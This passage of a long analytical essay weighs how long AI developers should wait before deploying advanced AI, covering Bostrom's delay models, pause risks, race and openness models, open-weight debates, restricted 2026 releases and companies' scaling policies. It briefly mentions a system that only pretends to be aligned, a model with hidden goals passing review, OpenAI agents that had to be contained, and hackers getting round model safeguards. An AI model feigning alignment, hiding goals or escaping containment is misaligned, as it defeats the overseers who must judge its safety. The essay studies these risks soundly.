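Wars and pandemics that could end humanity barely affect the larger thresholds. Bostrom derived the 2.5% from normal life expectancy, which does not account for extinction. Adding the 0.08% a year implied by Ord's estimates for non-AI hazards would raise the 19% threshold by only half a percentage point. The paper's case against waiting rests on deaths from heart disease, cancer and old age, so citing it as evidence that the world is too dangerous to wait for safer AI is a misreading.

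The constant rate of 2.5% also exaggerates how many people would die in the first few years. The paper puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, roughly 0.8% of the world's population. This is compatible with an average of 40 remaining years because most people alive today are young and will mostly die later. At 0.8%, the threshold for 10% safety progress would be about 6% instead of 19%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 50% would be about 19 years instead of nine. The true values within the paper's framework lie between those given by the two rates, since people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age.

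His own refinements change the result less than this. With 10% progress and a starting risk of 50%, the best wait becomes 11.3 years if people discount the future by 3% a year. It falls to 6.7 years if life after the launch is also twice as good, and rises to 8.4 if people value each extra year of life less than the one before.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. An 80-year-old with cancer has much more to gain from an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually make the best date earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He accepts that an old person may prefer a later date for a grandchild's sake, but younger people may want an earlier one for their parents.

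### Reaching AGI quickly and then pausing

In his later models, Bostrom drops the unrealistic assumption that safety improves at a constant rate. He separates the time it takes to reach AGI from any pause between having it and deploying it. Before AGI exists, researchers have to practise on weaker systems. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it to help with safety research, so he expects rapid progress at first, then a slowdown soon after.

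In his main example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. The risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years, and by less than a quarter of what is left over the next five. If AGI is available now and its initial risk is 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. The best pause is under four months if the initial risk is 5%, and just over six years if it is 80%. A project that starts with a 50% risk and pauses for 1.3 years still launches with a risk of about 26%.

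He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and the risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% of its value each year until then through safety work. If the project could have AGI immediately, it would do best to take it and pause for 1.3 years, launching at a risk of about 10.5%. If it waited the five years and then paused for the optimal time, it would launch about four and a half years later than in the first case, at a risk of about 9.4%. Rushing to AGI adds only about one percentage point of risk because most of the safety progress happens during the pause.

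This depends on the burst of progress, which is Bostrom's forecast rather than a measured rate. If the system only pretends to be aligned, as in Karnofsky's scenario, researchers who study it might learn much less than they hope, and would then have rushed to AGI for very little benefit.

The strategy also needs a lead of more than a year, which few developers have had, and the initial rush may provoke rivals to hurry too. If a rival's system is much less safe, the threshold in the extended model rises as soon as the rival catches up, and the planned pause can last only as long as the remaining lead.

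Tests are another reason not to settle on a date in advance. In one version of Bostrom's model, the developer doesn't know how dangerous its system is, but tests it each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk of catastrophe fails such a test 30% of the time. The best policy is then to launch sooner after repeated passes and later after failures. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait in one scenario from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, it shortens the wait by two years and raises the risk slightly. These tests rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they are worthless if the leaders have already decided to launch regardless of the results, as may happen at a company that fears a rival.

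### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several would make the outside threats worse. Work might continue in secret, or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. A campaign could draw governments' attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify the race. Some countries might be tempted to cheat on an international agreement, or accusations of cheating might lead to conflict. In any case, the world would spend longer exposed to the dangers of existing AI.

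Other items on the list concern politics at home. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. People who warned of a disaster could lose credibility if it doesn't happen. Regulators might impose paperwork that slows useful products without addressing the real dangers, and AI companies might respond to the pressure by uniting against it and sidelining their safety researchers. He also worries about a pause that never ends, or one that needs such strong enforcement that governments become more totalitarian.

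One commenter objected that much of this describes a failed pause and so doesn't count against a successful one. But people who call for a pause can't know beforehand which kind they will get. Suppose a successful pause would cut the AI risk from 20% to 10%, while a failed one would raise it to 25% by driving the work to careless developers. Attempting a pause would then lower the expected risk only if it had more than a one-in-three chance of success. The list doesn't include such probabilities, so it gives things to check but doesn't show that pauses are usually harmful.

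How dangerous a pause is depends on who pauses. Bostrom most favours the frontrunner using some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority to enforce it, and it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. In the extended model, it is also the best choice for almost any project with a lead. But leads are short. A government moratorium can last longer, but he thinks it carries more risk of bureaucracy, militarisation and abuse of power. An international ban could close the military loophole, but it might become permanent.

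He sees room for a more modest option between these. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. In the extended model, this would lower *ρ* for everyone, which a single company can't do by pausing.

### Objections from people who count the future

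In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom was struck by Bostrom's exclusive focus on people alive today, since Haggstrom regards Bostrom's earlier work as part of the foundation of longtermism, the view that the distant future deserves great moral weight. Bostrom had shown in a 2003 paper that, on an impersonal view, even very long delays could be best if they lowered existential risk.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued in the discussion of Bostrom's paper that it misrepresents even living people, who want more than additional years of good life. They may also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. He objected that in the surgery analogy, a planner decides on the operation without asking what the patient wants. Bostrom answered that he was not defending the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics, and that it was useful to work out what each element of a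 more complex view implies.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the discussion took place, objected more strongly. He argued that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality. He also thought the paper often presented conclusions as general advice when they followed only from the person-affecting view. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations, so that view is closer to actual policy than one that counts all possible people equally. Habryka accepted that people care less about the future, but he thought that was very different from not minding extinction at all.

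One commenter defended the paper by citing a survey in which most participants did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. The commenter also stressed that real people, including readers' own parents, would die because of a delay. Those deaths would be a serious harm, and a view that gives them no weight is hard to defend. But a survey of how bad people consider extinction can't show how much risk of it they would accept in exchange for a longer life.

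Another commenter reran Bostrom's second model to see how much concern for future generations would change the result, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% safety progress a year, people maximize their own life expectancy, at 1,120 years, by waiting eight months. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait 11 years. The longer wait reduces the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%, though some of them would die before then.

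The same trade-off can be expressed as a hazard rate. For someone who gives humanity's future the same weight as the gain to people now alive, the loss from waiting starts at 1.3% a year, the average of 0.1% and 2.5%. With *k* = 10%, the threshold is then about 11.5%. If the future counts nine times as much, the threshold is about 3.3%, and if it counts 99 times as much, about 1.2%. Binder's 1% and Bostrom's 19% are therefore two ends of a scale, and much of the difference between them comes from an ethical disagreement that more data on wars or asteroids would not settle.

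Philosophers disagree about where on the scale one should be. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* argues that, other things being equal, we are required to create people who would have good lives. If that is right, every person-affecting view is mistaken, and many of the alternatives treat the prospect of happy future generations as an additional reason to prevent extinction. Even someone unsure about the argument has a reason to choose a threshold well below 19%, because there are so many potential future people that even a modest weight on each adds up.

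Another objection considers only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom accepts that a longer wait would be worthwhile if effective anti-ageing treatments were developed without AGI. One commenter complained that he never estimates how likely this is, although he models the pace of safety research in great detail. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity had been slow and that AI short of AGI might speed it up, which would be a reason to pause as late as possible.

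### Whether faster progress lowers the total risk

People who care most about the long-term future may still want technology to advance quickly. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster progress in general probably makes humanity more likely to survive in the long run, even if it raises the danger for a while.

In their first model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Cumulative risk is the sum of the hazard rates over all future time, and if it equals *X*, the chance of surviving for ever is e^(−*X*). Faster progress doesn't change the hazard rate at any given level of technology, but it shortens the time the world spends at that level. Suppose humanity must pass through three stages of 20 years each, with hazard rates of 0.1%, 0.5% and 0.2% a year, before it is permanently safe. The cumulative risk is 0.16, so the chance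 of catastrophe is about 15%. At twice the speed, each stage lasts ten years, and the chance falls to about 8%.

If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, the cumulative risk may be infinite, in which case a catastrophe would eventually be certain and speeding up can't make it more likely. Stopping progress wouldn't prevent a catastrophe either, because the world would stay at its present hazard rate forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century again.

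This first model doesn't explain why the future should become safe, so an extended version adds a government that can give up some consumption to reduce risk. In a poor society, extra consumption is worth a lot, so people accept dangerous technology. As the society grows richer, extra consumption matters less and staying alive matters more, so the government spends more on safety. The hazard rate may then rise and later fall, much as some economists expect pollution to do as countries develop. Faster growth would bring the safer period forward.

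Their argument applies only when everything that affects risk speeds up together. They give a counterexample in which technology makes the world more dangerous while separate safety measures improve at a fixed pace. In one version, technology advances slowly enough that the cumulative risk (the hazard rate added up over all time) is 2, which leaves a 13.5% chance of survival. If technology speeds up past a certain point and the safety measures don't, the cumulative risk becomes infinite and the chance of survival drops to zero.

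They also find that faster progress has an ambiguous effect on transition risks. As Christiano argued, it may only bring these dangers forward, and if rushing makes disaster more likely, it can increase the total risk.

Both limits matter for Magma, which would be speeding up only AI and taking a transition risk. If all progress, including safety research, went twice as fast, *k* would double to 20%. Under Binder's rule, Magma could then deploy after 23 years instead of 39, at a risk of 0.5% instead of 1%, and its overall chance of success would rise from 95% to 97%. But if only AI capabilities advanced faster, *k* would stay the same, and Magma would gain from having a dangerous system sooner only if that made safety research more productive, as Bostrom expects. Its rivals would probably get their own dangerous systems sooner too, which would raise *ρ* and leave Magma with worse choices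 than before.

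## Openness and secrecy

Magma could speed up its rivals by publishing its work, but it can publish some of that work and withhold the rest. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom points out that openness has several dimensions and that each is a matter of degree. Even the most open developers of 2017 could have been more open, for instance by installing webcams so that outsiders could follow research conversations and management meetings.

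### Five things a project can share

A project can share its model weights, its research on making models more capable, its research on making them safer, facts about how far it has got, and access for outside examiners. These affect the threats from outside in different ways:

| What Magma shares | Outside threats it may raise | Outside threats it may lower |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Misuse; rivals catching up | Control of AI by one company or state |
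| Capability research | More rivals, closer behind | Control of AI by one company or state |
| Safety research | Deployment by a project that would otherwise have waited | Accidents at rival projects |
| Facts about progress | Racing between close rivals; sabotage or war by states that fear defeat | Racing caused by exaggerated fears |
| Access for examiners | Theft by way of an examiner | Rivals' suspicion that Magma is cutting corners |

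Publishing the weights removes the reason to steal them, but only because it gives them to everyone, including would-be thieves. A rival can't learn how to build anything from facts about progress, such as test results or a planned launch date, though those facts may alarm it.

Safety research and capabilities research overlap. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so a rival may catch up by reading Magma's safety research.

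### How openness tightens a race

Bostrom expects openness about code and scientific ideas to do the most harm late in a race. If every developer has the same algorithms, they can differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. He imagines a safety measure that takes six months to design, install and test once the rest of the system works. A developer with a two-year lead can do this work and still be first, but in a close race it would lose the lead, possibly to a developer that skips the measure.

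Making a system safe may also make it worse at its job. If a safe version runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer needs a large lead to be able to use the slow version until researchers find something better.

A larger group of competitors is also harder to coordinate and more likely to include somebody reckless. Suppose each capable developer independently has a 10% chance of being willing to proceed without adequate safeguards. The chance that at least one is willing is 27% with three developers, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty.

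Openness may speed up AI development across the field, but Bostrom gives this less weight because a little more openness would probably only modestly change when advanced AI arrives. Companies might even invest less in research if they couldn't keep the results to themselves. If progress sped up, safety work could fall behind, because researchers already share most of it and it would gain less from further openness than capabilities work would.

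One argument for openness is that it makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise advanced AI. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who said in 2015 that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. Bostrom accepts that openness spreads control, but he doubts that many AI systems would reliably keep one another in check. If their developers started from the same published code, the systems might all have the same flaw.

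Any technology that makes attack much easier than defence is also a problem for a world with many independent powers. Suppose it became cheap to engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, and far too expensive to protect against it. Preventing that devastation would then require that no one able to make the organism released it, by accident or on purpose. Controls would be easier to agree on if there were fewer powers.

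How widely openness spreads control of AI depends on which resources are scarce. When algorithms are openly available, computing power matters more, which favours those who are already rich or powerful. But if chips are plentiful and the last step to advanced AI is a single new idea, openness favours small groups, because any group that finds the idea can combine it with published work.

Most of these costs come near the end of a race. If advanced AI is still far off, the methods Magma publishes today would probably have spread by then anyway. Magma could therefore publish freely at first and stop later. But Bostrom points out that a developer that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share the benefits of advanced AI. Its rivals would have just as much reason to fear its success.

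### Knowing where a rival stands

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams often take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that this depends on how much luck the race involves.

They keep most of the older model, with two states as the competitors, but the state with the better performance doesn't always win. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' capabilities minus their safety levels, then

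chance that state 1 wins = exp(*m* × *k*₁) / (exp(*m* × *k*₁) + exp(*m* × *k*₂))

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the result is a coin toss, and as *m* grows the better performer becomes certain to win, as in the older model. A state ahead by 0.1 wins about 62% of the time at a decisiveness of 5 and about 88% of the time at 20.

Learning a rival's position can make the race safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, because taking fewer precautions would seldom change who wins. If they discover they are nearly level, they may drop most of their precautions, because a small gain in performance could decide the race.

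In the main example, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, so each state regards a rival's success as almost as bad as a disaster. Public knowledge of both capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above about 6 and safer when it is below. At a decisiveness of 6, a state with an average lead wins about 95% of the time if both take equal precautions. Openness about capabilities therefore becomes the safer policy once luck has even a modest effect on who wins.

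Luck has this effect because close rivals gain little by cutting corners when the result is largely a matter of chance. If they know they are close, they soon become more careful. A state that knows only its own capability is slower to change because, though it may be weak, it can't tell whether its rival is far ahead or just as weak.

High decisiveness alone doesn't make public knowledge harmful. In the older model, where the best performer always wins, making capabilities public can lower the chance of disaster for two moderately hostile teams if their capabilities vary little, and raise it if they vary a lot.

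Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with Cold War cases. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Accurate information might have prevented some of that race. In the case of Sputnik, the first satellite, information spurred the race instead. The launch revealed what the Soviet Union could do when the two countries were close, and the Americans hurried to launch their own satellite four months later.

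These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they are too few to test it, and other explanations also fit them. The missile race, for example, began with a false boast, so it is better evidence about bluffing than about secrecy.

The model also assumes that states don't choose what to reveal and can't spy on each other. In the model, learning about a rival's position changes how careful a state is but not how capable it is. A real announcement often changes both, because rivals who see that something is possible learn where to direct their research.

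In the model, when the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, each state bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness and relies partly on the other's caution. If winner and loser contribute equally to the danger, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or the other's capability, the safety level falls by 45%, for instance from 0.8 to 0.44. Sharing weights or capability research makes it more likely that the loser's technology can cause a disaster, because more projects can then run a dangerous system.

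Whether Magma should publish its position therefore depends on the stage of the race. Since 2024, the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed hands so often that a small advantage can't have been decisive. In that situation, accurate public information is probably helpful. If the first superintelligent system would give its owner lasting dominance, the final months would be much more decisive, and telling a rival that it was only a few weeks behind could be dangerous. Magma could still inform a government in confidence, so that someone outside the company had time to prepare.

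### When a safety technique adds danger

Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques unambiguously good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Binder's model of deployment contains an exception, which he calls a risk compensation effect, after the idea that people given better protection may take more risks.

Suppose a government that fears nuclear war would deploy a superintelligent system once the risk of disaster fell to about 9%, whereas the best limit for humanity is about 1%. The government's system has a 12% risk, so it waits. Magma then publishes a technique that cuts the risk to 8%. The system is safer, but the government now deploys it, which exposes the world to an 8% chance of disaster that it did not face while the government was waiting.

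This doesn't yet show that Magma should have kept the technique secret. If the government's own research reduces the risk by 10% a year, the risk will fall to the government's limit of 9% in about three years, and the government will deploy then anyway. Publishing the technique has brought the deployment forward but also made it slightly safer. Secrecy is better only if something might prevent the dangerous deployment in the meantime, such as a more careful project deploying a system with a 1% risk. With Binder's background hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of that would have to be at least about one in six for secrecy to be better.

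The size of the improvement also matters. A technique that cut the risk from 12% to 0.5% would also lead the government to deploy, but at that level of risk deployment would be best for humanity too. The problem arises with modest improvements, which would lead a reckless actor to deploy when a careful one would still wait.

Sharing better research tools can make such an actor more patient. If Magma's tools let the government reduce its risk by 20% a year instead of 10%, each year of waiting benefits it more, and its limit falls from about 9% to under 5%. It then waits between four and five years and deploys a safer system than it would have without them.

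The exception also disappears if the recipient is about to deploy anyway. A company that fears a rival and intends to launch at a 12% risk will do less harm if it launches at 8%. Binder's effect is therefore a reason to ask what a recipient is waiting for before deploying, but a weak reason to keep safety research secret in general.

Publishing capability research may need more care. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models competition between states. In its model, the trailing state uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, as long as the two are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable. Publishing a method that lets it catch up could remove that restraint.

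### Sharing with careful actors

Karnofsky's answer to these problems is for Magma to share selectively, telling more to developers that would make a serious effort to avoid misaligned AI than to others. He notes that information about making AI safe often overlaps with information about making it powerful. Magma could discuss such material with a careful competitor without publishing it. It could still publish warnings about likely security holes or sources of misalignment, because the warnings might lead even a careless developer to change its methods.

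In Binder's terms, a careful recipient has a low limit. Suppose one developer refuses to deploy above a risk of 2%, and Magma gives it the technique that cuts the risk from 12% to 8%. The developer still doesn't deploy, because 8% is far above its limit. If the risk then falls by 10% a year, it will reach 2% after about 14 years instead of 18, so the technique saves four years of work without causing a premature launch.

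Deciding which developers count as careful is difficult, and Karnofsky leaves the question open. Magma's leaders may overestimate how careful their friends are and underestimate how careful their competitors are. A company may also become less careful if it runs out of money or its government takes it over, and it would still have the information Magma had shared. Developers excluded from the group might conclude that the others were working together against them, and speed up their own work.

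Karnofsky suggests that an international agency could help make these decisions. He also proposes deals between companies, including mergers and cross-ownership. Bostrom similarly favours cross-holdings of stock and joint research, because a company that gains from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners. In the race models, such arrangements lower enmity.

Magma could also share discoveries in return for a promise. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the trailing competitor gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, since either side loses by breaking it. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as working in a similar way, because states without nuclear weapons receive help with peaceful nuclear technology.

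This kind of exchange can work even if the recipient isn't careful by nature, but somebody has to check that it keeps its promise. Checking was easier with uranium plants than it would be with training methods. The leader also has to share something separate from what the other side gives up. Magma could offer AI tools for medicine to a rival, for example, but not a general method that would also improve the rival's frontier model.

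### The argument over open weights

The sharpest disagreement about openness concerns model weights, because their release is permanent. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that developers should withhold the weights of some future foundation models (general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks), at least at first. They did not claim that this applied to the models of 2023, and they thought open release had brought large net benefits until then.

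Their argument starts from a difference between AI models and ordinary software. Publishing a program's code usually helps defenders, because many people can find and fix bugs. If a developer publishes a capable model, an attacker can remove its safeguards and train it to do new harmful things. Researchers take a long time to find a model's flaws and often can't fix them easily. Even when they can, the developer can't make anyone install the repaired version, and a criminal exploiting the flaw has good reason to keep the old one.

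They also thought developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways. In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and widens access as it learns about the risks. Structured access lets people use a model through an interface the developer controls. A developer can also give the weights to researchers it has vetted and mark each copy so it can trace a leak.

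In *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), Eiras, Petrov and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They accepted that nobody can recall an open model, but argued that the benefits of openness outweigh its risks, now and if AGI arrives. In their view, open development would help maintain a balance of power and let many more scientists work on alignment. They also pointed out that developers can lose control of closed models through leaks. An early customer of the French company Mistral, for example, leaked one of the company's models.

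They argued that the main obstacle to nuclear and biological weapons is getting materials and equipment, not information. They said much the same about hacking. They wrote that there was no evidence that AI could discover zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, but they allowed that scientific progress might change this assessment.

Their argument about biology has held up better than the one about hacking. The 2025 laboratory trial fits the view that practical obstacles matter most, at least for novices. In hacking, two OpenAI models have since solved Zero Energy, AISI's simulated network with no planted attack route. Nobody can now assume that models only repeat attacks from their training data, though solving a simulated network is not the same as finding new flaws in widely used software.

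Neither group settled how well open weights protect against concentrated power. Seger and colleagues noted that frontier development requires money, chips, data and talent that few organisations have. If a company has 10,000 times as much computing power as a university, it can run 10,000 copies of a published model for every one the university can run. The original developer may even gain influence, because it can adopt outsiders' improvements and hire people who already know its tools.

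A hospital or a small country that has downloaded a model can keep using it if the developer raises the price, changes the rules or goes out of business. With structured access, the developer can withdraw the model. Seger and colleagues suggest giving the public a say in major decisions about AI, for instance through democratic boards within companies. That might limit a company's power over everyone else, but only if its leaders could not overrule the board.

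In July 2026, while the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI, Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to contain OpenAI's agents. Supporters of openness can cite this as evidence that defenders need models they control. But this protection is fragile, as Alibaba showed when it later withheld the weights of its newest main model. If the few companies that can afford to train strong models stop publishing them, everyone else will have only the older models that were already released.

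People disagree less about whether to publish a particular model than about openness in general. Publishing a model no better than those already available adds little risk, but publishing the first model to give attackers some dangerous ability adds a lot and can't be undone. A developer could therefore withhold its strongest model while defenders prepare, then publish it once others of similar ability are freely available. This would satisfy much of what Seger and colleagues wanted, but anyone who relies on open weights to balance the power of the leading companies would always be some months behind.

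### The restricted releases of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview out of general release because of its hacking ability. Selected organisations, including AISI, had access. The case for limiting a release in this way is that it gives defenders a head start.

Mythos Preview's lead was short. GPT-5.5, which the public could use with safeguards, matched the model in AISI's tests that same month, and the open-weight Kimi K3 came fairly close in July. GPT-5.5's launch did not lead to a cyber catastrophe, so it is hard to tell how much harm Anthropic prevented by holding its model back.

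Somebody also reportedly gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a contractor, despite the restriction. Any selective release carries this risk, which grows with the number of organisations given access. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with ten organisations and 39% with fifty. A developer that keeps the weights can at least cut off an intruder once it notices the breach.

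OpenAI restricted some functions of a model instead of the whole model. Axios reported in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had classed the model as its first to reach the "critical" level of cyber risk, the highest in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI said at the launch that it planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards, which would make this a staged release.

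GPT-6 Astra's success in Zero Energy supports OpenAI's decision to hold those functions back, but AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, so the test doesn't show how well the public version's safeguards work. Restricting functions lets many more people benefit from a model, but it relies on safeguards that determined users may get around, as the hackers did in the 2025 espionage campaign. Restricting the whole model avoids this problem but leaves out many defenders.

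Organisations with the least money for security may need early access most, but developers have little commercial reason to choose them. Seger and colleagues warned that companies might favour researchers who support their market interests, and suggested that an independent body could decide who gets access. The same body could also decide which hospitals and power companies receive a new model before the public does. It would need people who understood both the model and the organisations' defences, and it would have to work quickly to be useful during a head start of a few weeks.

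### What secrecy hides

Even if nothing ever leaks, secret development means that fewer people can notice a mistake. Opening up a project makes it more likely that somebody reckless will get hold of its work, but also that somebody will spot a flaw. If each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of finding a dangerous flaw, ten reviewers have a 65% chance of finding it and fifty have a 99.5% chance.

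Reviewers inside one company are not independent, though, because they read the same documents, share the same assumptions and may hope for the same launch date. Bostrom suggests that people can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because feedback on safety is less objective. Everyone can see when a model fails to write working code, but a model with hidden goals may appear to work perfectly. A few outsiders may therefore add more to a review than the same number of extra staff.

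A project can get help from outsiders without making everything public. Seger and colleagues note that even alignment researchers, who usually have to retrain a model, might be able to do so through an interface, so only those who study its inner workings need nearly full access. Magma could give each examiner only the access the job requires, which would limit what a thief could steal from any one of them.

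The examiners must also be free to investigate matters that Magma would prefer they didn't. Seger and colleagues warn of "independence by permissions", where outside researchers do good work but the developer decides what they can study. If Magma chooses the examiners, the questions and the parts of the report that become public, its rivals have little reason to believe a favourable result.

Secrecy also makes it easier to abuse a system. Magma's leaders might instruct it to serve them personally, or an official might use it against political opponents. Strict compartments make such abuse harder to detect, because each employee sees too little to understand what the whole project is doing. The Soviet biological weapons programme worked in closed cities that most maps left out. An accident at one of its laboratories caused an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, where residents could not object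 to the danger because they didn't know about it.

Magma can reduce the risk of abuse by publishing its goals, its rules for using its most powerful systems, and the names of those who can change them. This wouldn't help its rivals much, because none of this information explains how to train a model. Bostrom thinks this kind of openness would help projects with widely shared aims and build trust between developers. But published rules constrain Magma's leaders only if someone who doesn't work for them can check whether they follow the rules.

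## The argument that others will go ahead anyway

Magma's leaders might let outsiders check their work and learn that their next model carries a serious risk of catastrophe. They might build it anyway because they expect somebody less careful to build it if they don't. In Karnofsky's terms, they would accept action risk because they think inaction risk is greater. Their argument has four premises:

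1. Others will build such a system whatever Magma does.
2. Those others will be less careful than Magma.
3. Magma can reduce the total risk by staying at or near the front.
4. The risk that Magma's own work adds is smaller than that reduction.

If all four premises are true and only the total risk matters, Magma should continue. Someone who thinks it wrong to endanger people without their consent could accept all four and still refuse to take part, just as a surgeon may refuse to perform a reckless operation even though a worse surgeon will do it instead. Most objections, however, are to the premises.

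An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on them. Suppose that rivals' systems carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if Magma stops. Magma's leaders think that their own systems carry a 2% risk, and that their research and example would lower the rivals' risk to 16%. If the two risks are independent,

total risk = 1 − (1 − Magma's risk) × (1 − rivals' risk)

| Case | Magma's risk | Rivals' risk | Total risk |
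|---|---|---|---|
| Magma stops | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Magma continues, and its leaders are right | 2% | 16% | 17.7% |
| Magma continues, but its presence makes rivals hurry | 2% | 19% | 20.6% |
| Magma continues, but its own work is more dangerous than its leaders think | 5% | 16% | 20.2% |

Continuing lowers the total risk by about two points if the leaders are right, but a modest error about either their rivals or themselves would make continuing a mistake.

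### What the companies have written down

According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment applied regardless of what its competitors did.

In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic separated what it expects to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. It said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations alone because of a collective action problem. In its view, if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to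 prepare for.

Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models. A model reaches that level if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). Anthropic would also consider the level reached if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly largely because AI was doing the research, and seemed likely to keep accelerating.

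| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
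| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's own, and that Anthropic could add it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

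None of these covers a race against a close and careless rival, which is the case the argument is about. In such a race, Anthropic promises only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. According to its log of changes to the policy (2026), Anthropic had already clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but that is much weaker than a promise to pause.

The policy also limits how Anthropic may use the argument. If Anthropic finds that the risk from the industry's systems is high and justifies continuing partly because its own marginal risk is low, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide, but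 if the argument plays a major role in the decision, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors.

The first two commitments may become relevant soon. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers thought that help from AI was much of the reason. This doesn't establish that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, which concerns AI's abilities as a whole and is measured against progress without significant help from AI. But the estimate is close enough to the threshold that the definition of "twice as fast" now matters.

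OpenAI wrote a similar allowance into the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. It applies when another frontier lab develops or releases a system with high or critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only after rigorously confirming that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other lab's.

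The last condition would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards a lot. If they stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could lower its own to 60% and still be more protective. If every company had the same rule, the rest could all drop to just above the level of the worst. The condition about overall risk is the real protection, and it depends on how well OpenAI can estimate what an attacker would do with the rival's model. Strict safeguards at OpenAI add little if that model is easy to get and just as useful to criminals, but relaxing them could do a lot of harm if the model is less useful or its developer watches its customers closely.

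### Would others really go ahead?

The evidence for the first premise is fairly strong. Several American companies are close to the frontier, Chinese developers are some months behind, and no single company could stop them all by leaving. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

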